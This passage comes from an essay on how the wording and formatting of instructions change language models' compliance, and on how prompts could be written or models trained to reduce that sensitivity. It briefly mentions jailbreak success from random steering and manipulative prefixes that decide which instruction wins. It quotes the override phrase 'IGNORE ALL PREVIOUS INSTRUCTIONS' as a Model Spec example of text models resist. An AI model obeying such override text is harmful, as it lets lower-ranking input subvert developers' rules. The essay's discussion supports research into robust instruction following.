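*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) estimates how much the information that attention heads carried from each instruction pushed the model towards the first token of its reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, when the system prompt and the user disagreed, the system prompt's instruction had more influence in only 6.5% of cases. When the prompt attributed one instruction to a majority of people and the other to a minority, the majority's instruction had more influence in 71% of cases. The measure covers only a single token. It also counts the words about the majority together with the instruction, so it can't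 show which of the two had the influence.

Researchers can also directly increase the attention a model gives to its instructions. When the SpotLight method kept this at 10% or more of the model's attention, the share of test prompts in which a model followed every instruction rose from 43% to 51% on average across seven models. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* reports larger gains on some tasks with Llama-3-8B. Success at expressing a requested emotion rose from 69% to 88%, but accuracy on factual questions stayed at 62.5%.

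To find out whether capitals also work by raising attention, the museum would have to capitalise the rule while holding the model's attention to it at the level it had in ordinary type. If the improvement disappeared, that would show the capitals had worked by raising attention. Capitalised words often split into more tokens than ordinary ones, so fixing the rule's total share of attention would be easier than copying the attention weights token by token.

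Such an experiment also needs a random intervention for comparison, because if the museum disturbed the model and the effect of capitals vanished, the disturbance itself might be the reason. In the same study of Llama-3-8B, shifting the model's internal state in a random direction produced the target behaviour in 82.5% of jailbreak attempts, more than any of the targeted methods.

### Looking for a representation of priority

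If a model infers how binding a rule is, it should store the result somewhere before it replies. Researchers look for stored information by training a *probe*, a simple classifier, on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. A linear probe is used to find a direction in those numbers that tracks a property such as how binding the rule is.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, wrote 41 pairs of conflicting instructions and put one of each pair in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. A probe of Llama-3.1-8B's state just before it replied predicted which one the model would follow with 97% accuracy. A classifier given only which instructions were in conflict, how the prompt worded them and which was in the system prompt reached 80%. The model's state therefore contains information about the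 outcome beyond those features.

Steering the model along the average of four probes made it follow the system prompt in 53% of conflicts, up from 13%. Steering along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised the figure only to 16%. Information that a probe can detect may therefore have little influence on what the model does. The steering experiment covered one model and four kinds of conflict.

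These probes predict which instruction wins, not how binding the model takes it to be. If the model had a general representation of how binding an instruction is, a probe trained on formatting rules should also work on rules about tone, for example. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes averaged 68% accuracy on the category they were trained on and 50%, no better than guessing, on other categories. Zeng likewise found that the direction for conflicts between system prompt and user differed from the directions for authority, expertise and majority opinion. When Zeng tried to use the majority direction to strengthen the system prompt, it seemed to strengthen instructions regardless of who gave them, and some of its effects resembled those of a push in a random direction.

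The museum could train a better probe on rules followed by an explicit statement, either "Allow no exceptions" or "Allow sensible exceptions", and then apply it to rules without either sentence. If capitals moved the model's state towards "no exceptions", and pushing the state back restored the full answers to allergy questions, that would be good evidence that the model had inferred strictness. The cancelling note should also move the state back.

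### What the published results favour

Okamoto and colleagues ran an experiment close to these tests. They described the penalty for breaking a regulation as either a "fine" or a "charge". Compliance was lower with "charge", by 36 percentage points for Gemini at one penalty size. The two words are about equally short and common, and a charge sounds like a price the company may choose to pay, so the model probably responded to the meaning. But each condition had only 25 replies, and a price arguably differs from a punishment in content.

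*IH-Benchmark* (2026) compared three strengths of wording for a rule in the system prompt. When the rule conflicted with the user's request, models followed the simple version in 78.3% of cases and a firmer version in 93.2%, but the firmest in only 85.0%. DeepSeek V3.1's rate fell from 88.6% with the firmer version to 41.1% with the firmest. The firmer version also forbids overriding the rule, so it differs from the simple version in content as well as strength.

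Laddha and colleagues moved a policy and its label from the system message to a user message. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a file, every model followed the policy more often when it was in the user message. If models inferred priority from the source of an instruction, they should have followed the policy more often when it was in the system message.

| Result | Fits most easily | Why it doesn't settle the matter |
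|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues: a wording that people read the same way loses 12 points | Parsing difficulty or familiarity | People did not rate how much the limit mattered |
| Zhan and colleagues: putting the number last loses 18 points | Parsing difficulty | Word order may also change attention |
| Tsuchida and colleagues: Sonnet 5 follows "Never" far less than a direct order | Parsing difficulty or familiarity | The study used one sentence per style |
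| Tsuchida and colleagues: a reason hurts one model and helps another | None | A reason adds content, and either account allows both directions |
| Eliav: markdown and plain text differ little up to 40 rules | None | The layout of every rule changed at once |
| Geng and colleagues: real prefixes beat nonsense | Inference | Models may have learned to attend to text after such phrases |
| Geng and colleagues: nonsense also changes which instruction wins | Attention | Nonsense can look like the start of a new section |
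| Okamoto and colleagues: "charge" lowers compliance compared with "fine" | Inference | The words may differ in content |
| *IH-Benchmark*: firmer wording helps, the firmest less so | None | Content changed too, and neither account clearly predicts the fall |
| Laddha and colleagues: a policy does worse in the system message | Familiarity | Counts against inference from rank, but rank isn't form |
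| Dillitzer and colleagues: alternating capitals gain attention but lower accuracy | Parsing difficulty | The capitals were in answers, not instructions |
| Venkateswaran and Contractor: more attention raises compliance | Attention | Nobody changed the form of the instruction |

Most of these studies changed an instruction's form and counted how often the model complied, without varying the information the model had about the writer or controlling its attention, so nearly every row has more than one explanation. The evidence for inference comes mainly from changes that add information, and the evidence for parsing difficulty comes from awkward sentences. It is reasonable to expect different explanations for different features of form.

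### Attention as the means of inference

Both explanations can be true if a model acts on an inference through attention. This is possible because attention scores depend on what the model has already computed about each token, so they can reflect meaning.

If so, the museum has to combine the cancelling note with the experiment that holds attention fixed, because it can't choose between the accounts by measuring attention alone.

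| | Holding attention fixed removes the effect of capitals | Holding attention fixed leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **The note removes the effect** | Inference that works through attention | Inference that works another way |
| **The note leaves the effect** | A fixed habit of attending to capitals | Familiarity, parsing difficulty or some other fixed habit |

Each intervention would probably remove part of the effect, so the results would fall between the cells. Nobody seems to have published either experiment for the form of an instruction.

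The bottom left cell is the hardest to classify, because a model could have learned a fixed habit of attending to capitals from people who did infer from them what the writer wanted. The habit would work well for a typical writer, but it would work badly for the museum if its staff capitalise everything, even if they explained this to the assistant.

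## Writing instructions for models that react to form

The museum has to write its system prompt before those experiments are done. Most practical advice comes from the guides that developers publish for their own models. Over the past two years, developers have moved from recommending more explicit instructions to recommending fewer and calmer ones.

### From louder instructions to quieter ones

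In 2025, Anthropic advised developers to give its Claude 4 models explicit instructions. It had trained those models to follow instructions more precisely than earlier models did, so customers who wanted them to go beyond the request might have to ask for that explicitly.

Anthropic's advice about emphasis came with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Developers had written forceful prompts because older models often failed to use a tool when they should have. The two newer models responded more to the system prompt, so the same prompts could make them overuse tools. Anthropic suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when" with "Use this tool when". Both versions are orders with the same condition, so they differ almost only in emphasis. Anthropic also reports that "If in doubt, use [tool]" causes overuse in Opus 4.6, but that overuse comes from the instruction's content, since it tells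 the model to use the tool in doubtful cases.

OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5, *Model guidance*, gives developers the more general advice to keep words like ALWAYS, NEVER and must for "true invariants", such as safety rules and required output fields. For judgement calls, it recommends decision rules, which state when to act. One sample prompt allows a second search if a required fact is missing, but not just to improve phrasing. Reserving the strong words in this way fits the implicature account, in which MUST is informative only if the writer leaves it out of softer rules.

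Only part of this advice carries over to the newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* has no advice about absolute words, and one of its sample prompts says the final answer "must always be fully self-contained". Anthropic still publishes its advice about "CRITICAL", but asks developers to treat any technique that names a model as measured on that model, so anyone using Claude Fable 5.2 would have to test the advice.

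Both companies still tell developers to review old instructions. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic recommends this even for prompts written for Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, the models just before it. OpenAI suggests revisiting the instruction "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra already writes concisely.

Old instructions can go wrong for reasons unrelated to their form. Earlier Claude models overused bullets and bold type, so developers told them not to. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* reports that this model tends to format too little, and advises developers to delete such rules or replace them with a rule for when formatting is appropriate. The old rule corrected a habit that the new model doesn't have, and it would probably do the same harm in any wording.

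### What Anthropic deleted from Claude Code

Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 "with no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

Anthropic kept some of that text by moving the instructions for code review and verification into skills, which the agent loads when it needs them. Other passages repeated the tool descriptions, because earlier models sometimes needed to be told twice. Anthropic also dropped some strict rules. The old prompt told Claude to "default to writing no comments" and limited any comment to one short line. This was wrong for users who like comments and for very complex code, but Anthropic accepted that because older models often wrote incorrect comments. The new prompt tells Claude to "Write code that reads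 like the surrounding code" and to match its level of commenting.

On the attention-dilution account, the deleted lines had been taking attention from the rest. Some also competed with other instructions on the same subject, which did the most harm in Liu's experiments. Anthropic found single requests containing both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". On the implicature account, the capitals and the word "never" had suggested that the writer wanted no exceptions. Without them, the model could infer from a heavily commented project that its owner likes comments.

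The result may need neither explanation. Anthropic credits the newer models' better judgement, and if those models write sensible comments without the old rules, the rules were redundant. "No measurable loss" also doesn't mean anything improved, and an evaluation that checks only whether the code works would miss a change in the comments.

Two more prompts would help to separate the possibilities. One would keep the old rules but remove the capitals and absolute words. The other would replace the deleted rules with the same amount of irrelevant text. Anthropic would then score how well the comments suit each project. If the padded prompt did as well as the short one, length was not the problem. If the rules without emphasis did clearly better than the originals, emphasis was part of the problem. Outsiders have no official copy of the original or the shortened prompt, because Anthropic publishes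 the system prompts for its consumer apps but not for Claude Code (Willison, 2026).

### Giving a reason

Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for an instruction. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with a longer sentence explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and won't be able to pronounce them.

The two instructions differ in more than form. The second drops the capitals and also tells the model about the text-to-speech engine. A model could infer from this that it should avoid emoji and tables too, and that an ellipsis is harmless in a caption that won't be read aloud. If the second version works better, the extra information may be the reason.

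In tests by Tsuchida and colleagues, adding a reason to an instruction helped one model and hurt another. However, the tests only checked whether the agent wrote one exact comment, so they couldn't detect the benefit Anthropic describes, that Claude can generalise from the explanation. A fairer test would give a model the ellipsis rule with and without its explanation and count everything in its replies that a speech engine can't pronounce.

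Anthropic's reports support giving reasons for instructions, but they include no figures. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says the model tends to perform better when it understands the intent behind a request. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic provides a block of text that stops an agent from pausing to ask permission. Anthropic reports that much of the effect comes from the opening, which tells the model that the user isn't watching, but warns that the block can also make the model less likely to ask about genuinely ambiguous requests.

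Leaving out the reason for a rule may also do harm. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the instructions given to two models in Claude's chat app. Fable 5's prompt told it to write reports and explanations without bullets unless the user asked for a list. Fable 5.1's prompt allows lists where they make things clearer, and explains that formatting can seem too formal in a personal chat. Breunig partly blames the old, unexplained rule for Fable 5's habit of packing "short, curt points" into dense paragraphs. If so, the model kept to the letter of the rule and missed its purpose, but Breunig didn't test this explanation.

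Giving a reason for a rule can also narrow the rule by accident. If the museum asks for short replies because visitors read them on their phones, the assistant might write 200 words to a visitor who mentions a laptop.

### "Can you suggest some changes?"

When asked "can you suggest some changes", Claude sometimes only gives suggestions, which Anthropic links to training for precise instruction following. Anthropic recommends "Change this function to improve its performance" instead. This wording asks for an edit, while the original literally asks for ideas, so it changes the request rather than making it firmer. People use "can you suggest" for both, and the sentence alone doesn't show which they mean.

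A developer can specify in the system prompt whether the model should make changes by default. Anthropic supplies one block of text that tells Claude to do so, and another that tells it to wait until the user clearly asks. Anthropic suggests the second for Fable 5, which occasionally does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email. If museum staff use the assistant to edit exhibition labels, the prompt could include "When someone asks for suggestions, list them and leave the label unchanged."

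### How much weight the guides can bear

Developers see far more use of their models than any published experiment covers, but they usually report their experience without the data. Anthropic, for example, states that a short instruction to be brief (its sample is about 90 words long) works as well on Fable 5 as a list of every habit to avoid, but it doesn't say how it compared the two.

The companies' own prompts don't always follow their advice either. Anthropic's sample prompts still include "you MUST read the file before answering" and "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points", although a rule about bullet points isn't really an invariant. The samples may be out of date, or the emphasis may still help.

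Anthropic evidently doesn't expect one wording to suit every model. It publishes several versions of a block about medicine doses for children and asks developers to copy the one for their model exactly. The versions differ in content and form, and Anthropic doesn't explain why.

### A procedure for drafting

The evidence is too thin for a list of phrases that always work, but it does support a way of working.

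1. *Write the plain version.* State each requirement once, in the most ordinary words available. OpenAI recommends starting with the smallest prompt that still makes the product do its job. Anthropic suggests showing the draft to a colleague who knows little about the task, since wording that confuses the colleague will probably confuse Claude.
2. *Mark which rules allow exceptions, and say so in words.* For each rule, think of a case where you would want the model to break it, and a case it might wrongly spread to. One of Anthropic's blocks about children's medicines covers the second danger by telling Claude to give adults the standard dose as usual.
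3. *Keep emphasis scarce.* Save capitals and words like "never" for the one or two rules that have no exceptions. Both accounts predict that emphasis works best when it is rare.
4. *Test two or three rewordings on the model you will use.* Include cases where the rule should give way.
5. *Retest when the model changes.* OpenAI tells developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family and start from a fresh baseline. Keep the instructions you delete, because an old habit can come back. Breunig found that Anthropic had dropped and later restored guidance against words such as "honestly".

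The fourth step needs more replies than people usually expect. With 20 allergy questions, of which the assistant answers about 15 properly, even a 25-point gap between two wordings could be due to chance. The museum should therefore collect about 200 allergy questions, since mistakes about allergies do the most harm.

If the rewordings score about the same, the museum can keep whichever its staff find easiest to read. If the scores differ widely, that model's compliance depends heavily on the wording, and it may be better to enforce the requirement outside the prompt. A program could count the words and send long replies back for shortening. OpenAI similarly recommends using its Structured Outputs feature over describing a data format in the prompt.

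Sometimes no wording will get the behavior you want. Claude Fable 5.2 has an effort setting that controls how much it thinks, and in Anthropic's tests, telling it to answer without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort or above. The setting barely changes reply length, though, so a word limit belongs in the prompt.

### One prompt, rewritten

Suppose the museum's staff have added a line every time something went wrong, and the system prompt now looks like this:

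```
CRITICAL: You MUST ALWAYS keep replies UNDER 100 WORDS!!
IMPORTANT: ALWAYS be concise.
You MUST search the events calendar before EVERY answer. If in doubt, search again.
NEVER use bullet points.
NEVER tell a visitor that a dish is safe for their allergy.
REMEMBER: replies MUST be UNDER 100 WORDS!!
```

A better version would be:

```
Keep chat replies under 100 words, because most visitors read them on a phone. Go over the limit if a visitor needs the detail for safety or access, such as the ingredients of a dish or a step-free route. The limit does not apply to letters.
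```

Search the events calendar when a visitor asks about dates, times or tickets.

Use a list for steps or when a visitor asks for one. Otherwise write in sentences.

NEVER tell a visitor that a dish is safe for their allergy. List the ingredients and refer the visitor to the café staff.
```

The new prompt has 98 words, up from 50. Most of the extra words state exceptions, which the assistant would otherwise have to guess from the capitals. The experiments on length give little reason to worry about an increase of this size.

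The new version no longer puts the word limit in capitals, because the limit has exceptions, which the prompt now names. It keeps "under 100 words" near the start of the sentence because models in the WISE tests did worse when the number came late. It also includes a reason, to help with cases that nobody listed, such as a visitor who has lost a child. Adding the reason is the edit with the weakest support, so the museum should test the prompt with and without it.

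The revised prompt omits "Be concise" and the reminder at the end. The length limit already makes "Be concise" redundant, and the phrase might make replies too short on a model that is concise by default. Anthropic found that it could delete repeated instructions for its newer models, but an older model might need the reminder, especially in long conversations.

Two of the edits deliberately change the content. The old calendar rule forced a search even when someone asked where the toilets were. The ban on bullet points made directions harder to follow, and the new rule states when a list is useful.

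The allergy rule is now the only one in capitals, which it keeps because the museum wants no exceptions to it. It also gains a sentence about what to do, in line with Anthropic's advice to tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do. But no wording can guarantee that the assistant will obey. Anthropic writes that a sample block about payments "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", and it tells developers to have a person approve every payment. The museum could have its software attach the café's ingredient list to any reply that mentions an allergy.

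## What form-invariant instruction following would require

The museum rewrote its prompt to suit a model that reacts to form. A developer could instead train a model for which such rewriting makes little difference. The developer would first have to define "little difference", because a model can treat matched instructions alike in one respect and differently in another.

### Three possible targets

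Each target applies to an agreed set of forms, $F$, such as the museum's four versions of its word limit.

*Equal compliance* means that the model has the same compliance rate for every form in the set:

$$\bar{C}_f = \bar{C}_{f'} \quad \text{for all } f, f' \in F$$

*Equal behaviour* means that the model has the same distribution of responses for every form:

$$p(y \mid f, x) = p(y \mid f', x) \quad \text{for every response } y \text{ and conversation } x$$

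Two individual replies may still differ, as two replies to the same wording do. But if behaviour is equal across forms, each possible reply has the same probability under every form, so anything the museum might measure, such as length, the rate of exceptions or the rate of compliance, has the same average.

*Calibrated sensitivity* means that form matters only as far as it is good evidence of what this principal wants. Let $w$ be what the principal wants, such as "no exceptions", $c$ the content of the instruction, and $h$ everything the model knows about the principal. Then the form may affect the response only through the probability of $w$:

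$$p(y \mid f, x, h) = g\big(y,\, x,\, P(w \mid f, c, h)\big)$$

Two forms of an instruction that are equally good evidence of the same wish must produce the same behaviour. The model's probabilities must also be calibrated, so that among the rules it treats as 80% likely to allow no exceptions, about 80% allow none.

A model can comply equally often with two versions of an instruction and still behave differently under each. Suppose the museum tests two versions of its limit on the same 100 conversations, 80 about ordinary matters and 20 about allergies.

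| Replies under 100 words | Plain | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions (of 80) | 80 | 64 |
| Allergy questions (of 20) | 4 | 20 |
| All questions | 84% | 84% |

The compliance rates are identical for the plain rule and the one in capitals. With the plain rule, the assistant goes over the limit only for people with allergies, which is what the museum wants. With the capitals, it goes over in 16 ordinary replies because it miscounts, and it cuts short every answer about allergies. Comparing ordinary questions and allergy questions separately reveals this problem, but could miss other differences. For example, the ordinary replies might average 90 words with one version and 30 with the other, and all would pass.

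The museum could look for differences that nobody thought of by training a classifier to guess, from a question and its reply, which version of the rule was in the prompt. If the two versions are equally common and the model behaves the same way under both, no classifier can be right more than half the time. With the figures in the table, a classifier that knew only the type of question and whether the reply was under the limit could be right 66% of the time.

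No model will meet either of the first two targets exactly, so the museum needs a tolerance, such as three percentage points. A small test may miss a real difference, so finding none doesn't show that the model is within the tolerance. If the true compliance rate is 90% under both versions, the museum needs about 1,700 replies per version for an 80% chance of showing that the two rates are within three points of each other.

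### Which differences should count

Testing for form invariance requires first deciding which forms a model should treat as equivalent. That depends on what principals want, and they probably want the model to ignore some differences in form and read others as evidence of their intent.

| Difference | What to do with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Ignore | A manager who pastes rules into a table has not changed their mind about them |
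| Length | Ignore | Padding can come from care or from doubt, so it is poor evidence of either |
| Politeness | Ignore | "Please" usually reflects manners rather than priorities |
| "Must" against "should" | Read | The two words normally state different obligations |
| Capitals | In dispute | Some writers save them for hard rules and others use them everywhere |
| Hesitant phrasing | In dispute | "Maybe keep it under 100 words?" can allow some leeway or soften a firm request |

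The first three verdicts hold only if the content stays the same. A heading that limits a rule to chat replies, or a clause that gives a reason, adds content that a model should take into account. The difference between "must" and "should" is also unclear in some cases. Zhan and colleagues scored their "should" sentences as strict requirements, and many managers use the word that way.

Hesitant phrasing is harder still. "If possible" states a condition, so a model should take it into account. "I think" and "maybe" could mean that the writer hasn't decided or finds it rude to give orders. A museum director and a new volunteer might mean different things by the same hesitant sentence.

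Researchers could settle some of these disputes by surveying people who write system prompts. They would show each writer pairs of instructions that differ only in form and ask whether the writer would object if an assistant followed one more strictly than the other. They would also ask which rules in the writer's own prompts allow exceptions. The first answers would show which differences in form people want ignored, and the second would show how much each feature of form reveals about how strict a rule is. The two could easily conflict, since people may want a model to ignore their capitals even if the capitals are informative.

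The verdict also depends on what the form is supposed to influence. If a visitor writes "I need the STEP-FREE route", the capitals help show which part of the request matters most, but they should not help the visitor override the museum's rule about allergies. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI in effect required invariance for conflicts between ranks by telling models not to let a lower-ranking message change how they interpret a higher-ranking principle. The spec's examples include the command "IGNORE ALL PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS" and the plea that thousands of people will die if the model refuses.

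An agreed set also needs a boundary, and any boundary will be somewhat arbitrary. Consider the series "must", "need to", "should", "should try to" and "ideally". Many readers would accept each neighbouring pair as near enough the same, but a model that treats every neighbouring pair alike has to treat "must" and "ideally" alike too. A developer can avoid this by drawing a line somewhere, but then a tiny change of wording at that line may cause a jump in behaviour. Calibrated sensitivity avoids this problem because the model can become gradually more willing to make exceptions as the wording weakens.

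### For and against ignoring form altogether

A fully form-invariant model would behave the same way across every form of an instruction that leaves its content unchanged. The museum could test one version of a rule and trust the result to hold after somebody tidied the sentence or moved it into a list. At present, nobody knows the effect of such an edit until they measure it.

Invariance would also be fairer to people who write differently. Awkward sentences such as "Your answer should have no length other than N words" lowered compliance in the WISE tests, and a person writing in a second language might well produce one. Neither that person nor someone who habitually writes "if it's not too much trouble" would learn that another wording would have worked better. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI now applies a similar principle to personalisation,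 that users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without it, and the same principle could apply to wording.

Third, form invariance leaves less room for manipulation. Geng and colleagues found that a well-chosen prefix often decided which of two instructions a model followed. With an invariant model, people would gain nothing by searching for such phrases.

The argument against full invariance is that it discards information about intent. In the earlier example of a writer who uses MUST mostly for hard rules, a reader who considers the word guesses correctly 80% of the time, while a reader who ignores it guesses correctly half the time. A principal who knows that the model ignores emphasis can state the priority in words, but many people won't know this, and a visitor typing one line on a phone won't write out a policy on exceptions.

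Calibrated sensitivity keeps the information, but it can be unfair to some principals even when it is accurate on average. Suppose 90% of principals use MUST like that writer, in half of all their rules, and the other 10% use it in every rule. Half of all rules are hard in both groups. Across all principals, a rule with MUST is then hard with probability 0.75. A model that always assumes 0.75 is right on average, but the true figure is 0.5 for the people who put MUST in every rule. This is why the definition includes the words "this principal". The model needs evidence about the individual, which it may not have at the start of a conversation.

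The best target probably depends on who writes the instruction. The developer of a system prompt has time to spell out exceptions and a strong interest in predictable behaviour, so little is lost if the model ignores form. A visitor may send only a single message, and its form may be the only evidence of what they care about. Ignoring form loses more in that case, so calibrated sensitivity to form is the better aim if it is achievable.

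### What developers say they want

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models increasingly need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The first of the new version's five values is faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI treats this value as the foundation of the others, and that models should grasp what people want rather than follow instructions word for word.

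The Spec also limits how far a model may go in that direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases its users did not foresee. OpenAI also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. It says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and raise these points when appropriate, but should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. This also applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself, so it covers system prompts.

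Mowshowitz also describes a discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions. According to that discussion, the model should try to cover every likely reading of an ambiguous request, and should check when the person might not endorse a request on reflection. It should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action or doing it indirectly.

Two other rules affect how much a model may infer from form. According to Cornelißen, the new Spec requires models to distinguish what a user has said from what the model has inferred, and never to let preferences inferred from context override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. If a developer applied this rule to form, a model could use the museum's capitals to guess how strict the word limit is, but not to override a written exception for allergies. Under the Spec, models also should not treat a one-off request as a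 lasting preference unless the user says it is one.

The other rule concerns OpenAI's own defaults. Users and developers can override some of these only with an explicit instruction. Implicit evidence, such as contextual cues or the user's history, can also override the lowest-ranking defaults, called guidelines. In the 2025 version, OpenAI gave the example of a user who permits swearing by asking for a realistic pirate. Mowshowitz reports that guidelines still work this way. A model can use the ranking to determine when implicit evidence is enough and when it needs an explicit instruction. This scheme is cruder than estimating a probability for every rule, but easier to test.

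In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic similarly aims for a middle course between literal and liberal readings of a request. Anthropic explains in the accompanying announcement that it gives reasons for its principles because specific rules can work badly in unforeseen situations or "when followed too rigidly". It keeps fixed rules, called hard constraints, for a few especially high-stakes kinds of behaviour. Full invariance suits these constraints, since no tone or phrasing should loosen them. Elsewhere, Anthropic's emphasis on judgement favours a model that uses whatever evidence of intent it has.

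Both companies therefore lean towards calibrated sensitivity, but their principles don't specify how much weight a model should give a word in capitals. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec because their answers are overdetermined and so teach little about difficult cases. Capitals are a difficult case, since a sensible person could argue for treating them as evidence of what is wanted or for ignoring them. Both documents also describe aims that the models may not meet. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may depart from the constitution.

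### Training a model to treat forms alike

A developer could use four main methods, alone or in combination. All four start from sets of matched instructions. People should check that the instructions in each set really match, because training will teach the model to ignore any differences between them.

**Adding paraphrases to the training data.** The developer takes a request, an instruction and a good response, writes several more versions of the instruction, and trains the model to produce the same response after each version. For a response $y^*$ and $k$ forms, training reduces

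$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{para}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{f} \log p(y^* \mid f, x)$$

This objective is the average "surprise" of the correct response, and it needs no change to the training software. It rewards a good average but doesn't penalise differences between wordings, so a model that does very well with nine wordings and badly with the tenth may still score well. The whole data set also has to be varied, because raters who are harsher about rules in capitals could undo the effect of the paraphrases.

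**Penalising differences.** Here the developer adds a term that grows when two matched instructions lead to different predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid f, x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid f', x)\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The training program runs the model on both versions with the same partial reply and compares its predictions for the next token. Suppose a reply has reached 95 words. The model ends it with probability 0.9 if the limit is in capitals and 0.6 if the limit is plain. The divergence is then

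$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23$$

and it falls to zero if the two probabilities become equal. They could become equal at 0.9, at 0.6 or at 0.1. The penalty is indifferent between these outcomes, so only the task term pushes the model towards the right one.

**Consistency training.** This method avoids that ambiguity by choosing one form as the reference.

1. The developer gives the model the reference version, such as the plain sentence, and saves its reply.
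2. A verifier or a judge discards bad replies.
3. The developer puts the other versions in place of the reference and trains the model to give the saved reply.
4. As the model changes, the developer collects fresh replies and repeats the process.

The training targets come from the model itself, so it doesn't have to imitate the style of an older model or a human writer. A variant matches the model's internal activations instead of its words. The second step, the filter, matters a great deal because models in the WISE tests met the word count only about half the time, even with the plain sentence. A developer who skipped it would be teaching the model to fail consistently.

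**Reinforcement learning scored on the worst form.** Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded a model for responses that passed a program. A developer can extend this by having the model answer each task under every form in a set, working out the pass rate for each, and rewarding the model according to the lowest. The aim is to find the model settings $\theta$ that achieve

$$\max_{\theta}\, \min_{f \in F}\, \bar{C}_f(\theta)$$

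Suppose three wordings have pass rates of 95%, 90% and 40%. Raising the first two to 100% would lift the average from 75% to 80% but leave the lowest rate at 40%. Under this objective, the score improves only if the lowest rate rises.

With ten forms and 16 responses for each, the method needs 160 responses per task instead of 16, and its estimate of the worst form is still noisy. Even if all ten forms had a true pass rate of 50%, the lowest observed rate would average about 31% by chance. Training would then target a different "worst form" from task to task. Pooling results over many tasks before picking the worst form reduces this problem, as does spreading the reward over all the weak forms instead of giving it all to one.

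Paraphrases and worst-form scoring are meant mainly to improve compliance, while difference penalties and consistency training are meant to make behaviour equal across forms. For calibrated sensitivity, the developer would instead need prompts from many principals, evidence of how each one writes, and a record of which exceptions each would accept. Training would reward the model for making the exceptions each principal wanted. Capitals from a writer who rarely uses them would then lead to a different reward than capitals from someone who uses them everywhere. Collecting the records would take the most work, because each principal has to say what they meant.

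### Forms that were not in the training set

People will always write instructions that no developer anticipated, so invariance is of limited use if it covers only the trained wordings. One reason to expect it to be uneven is that Pyatkin and colleagues found that models follow familiar constraints better than new ones. This suggests that skill at following instructions may not extend far beyond what a benchmark rewards, although they didn't test rewording.

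Compliance in the WISE results varied so much among the four "avoid" sentences that training on two of them might barely improve compliance with the other two.

Zhan and colleagues, Tsuchida and colleagues, and Eliav tested models as their developers released them. Their figures measure the gap that invariance training would have to close, but don't show how much of it the training would close. OpenAI is testing new training methods to teach the values in its Spec, according to Constantin, but the announcement of that work gives no figures on matched instructions.

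A good test would separate three kinds of novelty. Suppose a developer trains on positive sentences, "avoid" sentences and bulleted rules, all about word limits. The developer should then test

- new sentences of the trained kinds, such as a fifth "avoid" sentence
- new kinds of form, such as tables or rules in capitals
- the trained forms with new requirements, such as a required keyword

If the gap between forms shrinks only in the first test, the model has learned something about "avoid" but very little about invariance. The developer should run the same tests before training and on a copy of the model given an equal amount of ordinary instruction training, because getting better at following instructions in general may shrink the gaps by itself.

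### Solutions outside the model

The museum can't retrain its assistant, but it can change what the assistant receives.

One option is to rewrite every instruction into a standard form. A second model or a member of staff turns each of the four versions into "Keep replies under 100 words", and the assistant receives only that sentence. When the versions are rewritten to the same text, the assistant behaves the same way because its input is identical. This works even for a model that is very sensitive to form.

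The difficulty moves to the rewriting step, because a model that does the rewriting may also react to form. It may turn the version in capitals into "Never exceed 100 words under any circumstances", or drop an "if possible" that the manager meant. The museum writes its system prompt once, so a manager can read the standard version and correct it. Nobody can do this for visitors' messages, which arrive all day. For those, it would be safer to give the assistant both the original and the rewritten message, although this brings back some of the influence of form.

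A second option is to put the priority in a separate field, so that nobody has to infer it from tone. The museum's word limit could look like this:

```
rule: Keep replies under 100 words
applies_to: chat replies
exceptions: safety, access
priority: normal
if_unsure: give the longer reply
```

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec similarly recommends listing what an AI agent may do in a "ScopeOfAutonomy" record, with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and limits on tools, plus free text for anything else. Every scope must also have a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new scope. The platform can check some of these fields with ordinary software. If the maximum cost is $4,000, it can block a payment of $4,001, however the user phrased the request.

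Software can't enforce "exceptions: safety" in the same way, because the model has to read the field and judge whether a question is about safety. Unless its developer has trained it to respect such fields, "priority: high" is just another way of writing "IMPORTANT". Fields can also be overused, as capitals are. If every department at the museum marks its own rules as high priority, the assistant can't use the field to decide which rules matter most. The museum could prevent this by allowing only two high-priority rules, or by having staff rank the rules.

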